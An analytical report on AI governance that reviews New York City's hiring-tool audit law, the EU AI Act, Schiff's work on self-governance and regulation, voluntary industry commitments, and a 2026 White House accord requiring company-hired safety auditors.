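New York City has tested part of the case for mandatory audits. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. Each year, the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity, publish a summary of the audit on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the company or the outcome, but the employer still hires the auditor.

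The main calculation compares selection rates. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

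For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for evidence of compliance with the law. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The team could not say that the other employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two employers could buy the same software, and only the one that gave the software's score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell compliance from evasion, "null compliance".

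An employer might also commission an audit, dislike the result and decide not to publish it. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single violation. Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case could cost far more, and that a published audit could help someone bring one.

The audits that employers did publish have serious problems. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 they could find up to November 2024. Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, sometimes of most of them. The team calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, which they acknowledge is unlikely. Under a milder assumption, the figure was 28%.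 Some auditors used invented applicants, and in at least one case the scores were randomly generated, so they could not show how the tool treats real people.

Much of this was legal. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Companies also contributed to the law's weaknesses. Gerchick and colleagues cite *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), which found that industry lobbying had influenced the law's definition of the tools it covers.

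Enforcement was no better. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, although applicants would seldom know that an employer had used a tool unlawfully. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary of the review by the law firm DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including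 better handling of complaints.

Local Law 144 created work for auditors, as Schiff's interviewees had said a law would. It also produced public reports, which had been almost entirely hypothetical in 2022. But it didn't resolve the auditors' other complaints about unclear rules, poor data and clients who could decide how much to reveal. Its failure shows that a legal requirement can produce audits without much accountability. That doesn't refute Farley and Lansang's proposal, because the law lacks the detailed standards and effective oversight they want. Even a perfect audit under this law would cover only bias by race and sex, a small part of what companies promise in their principles.

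### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which Schiff's interviewees were waiting for, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few practices began in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. The duties of most interest to auditors concern "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring. The Act originally set these duties to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into products such as medical devices. Even on the original timetable, companies would have had only four months' experience of these duties by December 2026.

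Several of the 2022 findings therefore still hold. Regulation remains a strong motive, and the Act threatens companies with larger fines than New York's law does. Breaching the high-risk duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. Companies also remain uncertain about how to comply. The Commission justified the delay partly by the late arrival of technical standards for compliance, and the auditors had complained of much the same problem.

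The finding that audits concentrate on bias, privacy and explainability may become outdated sooner. The Act's duties for high-risk systems also cover human oversight, record-keeping and cybersecurity, so auditing only for bias will not be enough. But the Act does not generally require developers to consult the public, and they need not publish their full assessments, although they must register many high-risk systems in a public database.

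The independence of audits has changed least. Schiff and colleagues write that the Act calls for "mandated conformity audits", but most companies will face less outside scrutiny than that phrase suggests. The Act requires an outside assessor mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed one. The developer of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance, and one of its employees can sign off.

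## How much regulation does Schiff favour, and how far does he trust companies to govern themselves?

Schiff expects AI companies to keep doing much of their own oversight, but he gives several reasons to doubt that it will be enough. He trusts their technical knowledge more than their incentives. It is harder to tell how much regulation he wants, because he tends to compare options without choosing one. His main work on the question proposes no particular law, regulator or penalty.

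That work is *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026), a handbook chapter he wrote alone and released as a preprint in 2025. It is mostly a forecast, so readers can easily mistake what he expects for what he favours.

### Who leads, and who checks

Schiff describes AI governance as five choices: how far to centralise authority, how strictly to monitor and enforce, whether rules should be adaptable or lasting, whether private firms should lead or share control, and how many of AI's social effects to cover. He treats each as a scale with benefits and drawbacks at both ends.

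Schiff treats enforcement and leadership as separate issues, though people who argue about self-governance often combine them. The distinction is useful because a government can pass a law and hardly inspect anyone, as New York City did with hiring software, while an industry body could in principle inspect its members strictly.

Schiff begins his discussion of enforcement with fields such as food safety, transport and health care, where experts often consider monitoring essential for rules to work. Monitoring can mean testing a system before release, checking it afterwards, commissioning independent audits, collecting incident reports or giving whistleblowers a way to report problems. He adds that monitoring is often thought to achieve little without rewards or punishments.

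But a strict regime is expensive and can slow innovation, at worst without protecting anybody. A lighter one lets each industry use methods it already knows. Companies have full access to their own systems, so they might also check them more cheaply than a government that had to train many expert auditors. Schiff concludes that the best solution probably varies with context and lies somewhere between the extremes. That is sensible, but he doesn't say which contexts call for which solution, such as whether hiring software needs a government inspector or only an internal checklist.

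Schiff credits large companies with major advantages as leaders. They do most AI research, can pay for the best staff, and know things outsiders don't, such as where their data came from and which safety procedures are practical. They also have what he calls "natural incentives to cement their own leadership" by securing favourable rules and staying ahead of new competitors.

For Schiff, shared control should make AI governance more legitimate and accountable. He means control shared among government, civil society, the general public and the people AI systems affect, so a regime run by officials and company engineers would only partly qualify. But wider participation is hard to organise, many people know little about AI, and an organisation can consult the public for show, which critics call "participation-washing".

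### Planes, carbon, carrots and code

To show how these choices combine in practice, Schiff compares AI with four areas that already have established forms of governance.

| | Monitoring and enforcement | Who leads | Range of concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Strong and costly | Governments, with much industry involvement | Narrow, mainly safety |
| Climate change | More monitoring than enforcement | States, companies and civil society | Emissions, plus wider social aims |
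| Organic food | Minimal monitoring, inconsistent enforcement | Companies, with some public standards | Moderate, including health, animal welfare and the environment |
| Open-source software | Open code, no formal enforcement | Technical experts in many separate projects | Broad |

Aviation has the strictest regulation. A United Nations agency sets standards, and authorities in more than 190 countries enforce them, though poorer countries have fewer resources for enforcement. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change let each country choose its own target. Most countries have missed their climate targets, which Schiff attributes to the lack of enforcement and the freedom to withdraw. Open-source programmers publish their code, so anyone with the skill can inspect it, but projects can struggle to recruit and keep unpaid contributors.

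Outside auditors do much of the checking of organic food, and some work at the request of the producers they audit. Producers can therefore choose a favourable auditor or a favourable label. They also lobby to weaken the standards, for instance to allow significant pesticide use on food sold as "organic". Shoppers may learn little about how a chicken lived from other labels, such as "free range".

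Schiff sees similarities between AI governance and the governance of several other fields. Strict safety testing and the EU's large fines resemble aviation regulation. International agreements resemble climate policy, because countries endorse shared principles and then decide the details themselves. The habit of publishing code and model documentation comes from open-source software, though competition and trade secrecy now threaten that habit.

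Schiff compares AI audits, labels and voluntary codes to organic food certification. A company that hires its own AI auditor is in a similar position to a farmer who picks a certifier. Private firms lead AI auditing, and his interviews with auditors found that these firms have a conflict of interest.

Even so, Schiff thinks these schemes may work if they are well designed, and he calls their development a possible turning point for AI governance. This is reasonable, since buyers can learn things from an honest certificate that they could not find out for themselves. But he doesn't explain in the chapter what good design would be. The criteria in his audit study, such as independence and open reporting, suggest part of an answer.

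The comparison with organic food may make AI auditing look better than it is. The EU and the United States have official organic standards that certifiers can check farms against, while AI auditors often have no definite standard to use. Consumer pressure, which drove much of organic labelling, will also do less to improve audits of hiring tools, because a job applicant can't easily refuse an employer's software the way a shopper can refuse food whose label they distrust.

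A bad label can also do harm by reassuring people. Schiff's CV lists a series of talks since 2024, with Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and others, on how ethics commitments and audits influence public trust in AI. If audits raised trust regardless of their quality, companies with the most to hide would benefit most from weak audits.

### What he expects and what he recommends

Schiff is fairly confident that companies and experts will continue to dominate AI governance in the near term. He writes that nearly everyone agrees the public should take part, but that its role remains "mostly nominal". For example, when governments invite public comments, experts send most of them. He sees little reason for this to change while AI stays so technical and companies hold so much of the relevant information.

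The other is that governance will concentrate on bias, transparency, privacy and safety, which software tools and company procedures can at least partly address, while nobody has a simple test for whether AI is making work less meaningful or society more unequal. Schiff suggests that two layers could result: a tight technical regime similar to aviation's, and a looser set of social goals whose progress depends on how effective their advocates are.

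Schiff makes both predictions without endorsing the outcomes. He warns that a narrow focus may leave out many critical harms, and he calls efforts to involve the public "laudable", although he doubts they will have much influence.

Schiff is less willing to predict how strong monitoring and enforcement will become. That depends on whether standards bodies and audit schemes succeed, and a single disaster could change the politics. He notes that growing awareness of deepfakes has arguably already led to a rapid spread of laws on fake intimate images and political deception.

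His recommendations are much less detailed than his forecasts. He suggests that researchers and practitioners develop adaptable rules and experiment deliberately with audits, public participation and different degrees of centralisation. This is closer to a research programme than a regulatory one, which suits someone who thinks nobody yet knows what works. But experiments take years, and companies would largely govern themselves in the meantime.

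### The case for voluntary commitments

Defenders of voluntary commitments are less concerned about that. When seven American AI companies made safety commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, welcomed them, arguing that governments and companies can write and revise such commitments much faster than laws. It also said officials could draw on the expertise of the people building the technology, and oversee it without hindering innovation.

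Hemphill and Longstreet add in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk* that voluntary rules are not tied to one country's legal system. A company can apply the same code in every country where it operates, while a law usually applies only within its own jurisdiction.

Schiff himself gives one of the best examples in favour of company self-governance. EU officials had worked on AI for years when generative AI became popular in late 2022, but it still largely took them by surprise. They then had to revise a major law while the technology kept changing, whereas a company could have rewritten its own voluntary code much sooner.

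Schiff accepts most of the argument about expertise but is divided on speed. He points out that governments responded fairly quickly to generative AI by changing the draft AI Act and founding several national safety institutes, but he isn't sure that large institutions can keep up that pace.

Schiff is most sceptical about flexibility, because climate policy shows how countries can use flexible commitments to promise a great deal and deliver much less. He also mentions the 2025 AI summit in Paris, where the American and British governments criticised the commitments others had made, as a sign of how easily voluntary cooperation between countries can break down.

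Hemphill and Longstreet, who defend voluntary governance, concede that it lacks effective enforcement and may allow people to justify bad behaviour more quickly than formal regulation would. They want incentives to make up for these weaknesses, and cite research in which industry rules combined with government oversight appear most promising. Schiff could probably accept that. The Center for Data Innovation went further and urged the Biden administration to steer Europe away from the AI Act. Nothing in Schiff's chapter supports using voluntary commitments as a reason not to legislate.

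According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), 15 companies had joined the 2023 commitments by the end of that year, Apple followed in July 2024, and President Biden's executive order on AI built on the commitments. Voluntary commitments can therefore prepare the way for government action. But the order was never a law passed by Congress, and it did not survive the change of president.

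### Why stronger rules got harder to pass

A legislature that starts with voluntary measures may find it hard to add penalties later. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined how American states began making AI policy between 2019 and 2022, when Democrats and Republicans often agreed on it. They surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states and studied four debates over AI regulation in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

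Jacobson and her colleagues identify four things that can set the parties against each other: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who joins the debate, and which existing policy area the issue falls into. Early on, all four were unsettled, so a bill's supporters could choose the policy area where it would meet least resistance, which Jacobson and her colleagues call "subsystem shopping". For instance, a legislator worried about biased pricing algorithms might win votes from both parties by presenting a bill as insurance regulation, but lose one party's votes by presenting it as a racial justice measure.

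The opportunities then narrowed as AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties, lobbyists coordinated better, and agreement on mild measures gave way to disputes over stronger ones. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* describes a similar split in Washington, where Democrats generally want more safeguards and Republicans mostly prefer a hands-off approach.

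Jacobson and colleagues emailed their survey to 7,355 legislators, but only about 2% responded. The respondents were fairly representative, apart from a slight excess of Republicans. The case studies also covered only measures that had passed, and bills that failed may have been more partisan from the start.

If the findings hold, they support both sides of the argument over self-governance. Voluntary commitments are easier to agree on, which matters when a legislature is deadlocked. But waiting until everyone understands AI better looks riskier, because the votes for enforcement may disappear in the meantime.

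The paper also suggests a possible reason for Schiff's caution. Supporters of early bills did well partly by bringing in experts, especially academics, whom both parties trusted. An academic who campaigned for one side's bill might lose that trust, though Schiff doesn't give this as his reason for holding back.

### Schiff's public comments

Schiff's clearest public endorsement is of the standards agency NIST. In 2024 his Purdue lab joined a NIST consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations, formed to support the new US AI Safety Institute. In Purdue University's *GRAIL joins new Department of Commerce consortium dedicated to AI safety*, he called NIST "the right party to lead this charge". He praised it for collaborating openly, considering both the social and technical sides of AI, and trying to balance specific guidance with flexibility.

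This shows confidence in a public body, but not necessarily a wish for more regulation. NIST's AI guidance is voluntary, and the agency does not police companies. A press release about joining a consortium is also an unlikely place to express doubts about it.

Schiff's talks tend to survey the arguments. Several have "Debates, Dilemmas, and Decisions" in their titles, and in 2024 he spoke on whether bipartisan agreement over AI would last. He has also taken part in the public debate. His CV lists AI policy coverage by *Marketplace*, *The National Desk* and *Communications of the ACM* from 2025 and 2026.

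Schiff's CV also lists a 2025 conference paper on radiology, *The 'Wild West' of Medicine*, written with Ganesh and Anderson. It is about "grassroots" AI governance, the kind that emerges in a profession without settled rules. Hospitals can make rules too, alongside regulators and AI developers, by deciding which tools their doctors may use and how.

### The White House Accord

The largest current experiment in self-governance is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. The commitments are voluntary, and "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

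The Accord originally gave no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

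Schiff does not appear to have commented on the Accord. The judgements that follow are based on his published tests, but they are not his own.

The Accord does fairly well on specificity, one of the five features Schiff and his co-authors look for in such documents. Anyone can check in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. The board reviews also provide some follow-up.

The Accord does worse on enforcement, because a company that misses a deadline may be embarrassed but breaks no law. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract in December and have no findings to show a year later. The White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Legal force would change this assessment considerably.

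The auditors' independence is also doubtful. Each company hires its own auditor, much as organic food companies do. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Even an honest auditor can miss a serious problem if the client has left it out of the contract.

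The Accord closely fits Schiff's forecast about leadership. Companies and officials settled the dates between them, and the commitments concern the safety of models rather than, say, their effect on jobs. The government is involved, but the Accord falls well short of what he means by shared control.

Defenders can fairly point to its speed. If the companies keep to the timetable, all six will have outside auditors about three months after signing, while the EU spent years preparing its rules for high-risk systems and then proposed delaying them. This speed is an advantage if the auditors get proper access and somebody outside the company sees their findings.

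A draft bill from June 2026 would require both. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, companies would have to give independent verifiers sufficient access to their materials. The verifiers would report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so companies could no longer keep a bad audit private. Schiff's lab had joined NIST's consortium to support this center under its earlier name, when it was a safety institute. State attorneys general could also ask for the reports, and verifiers could refer violations for legal action. The bill would also override state laws on the development of AI models, which is a large concession to the companies.
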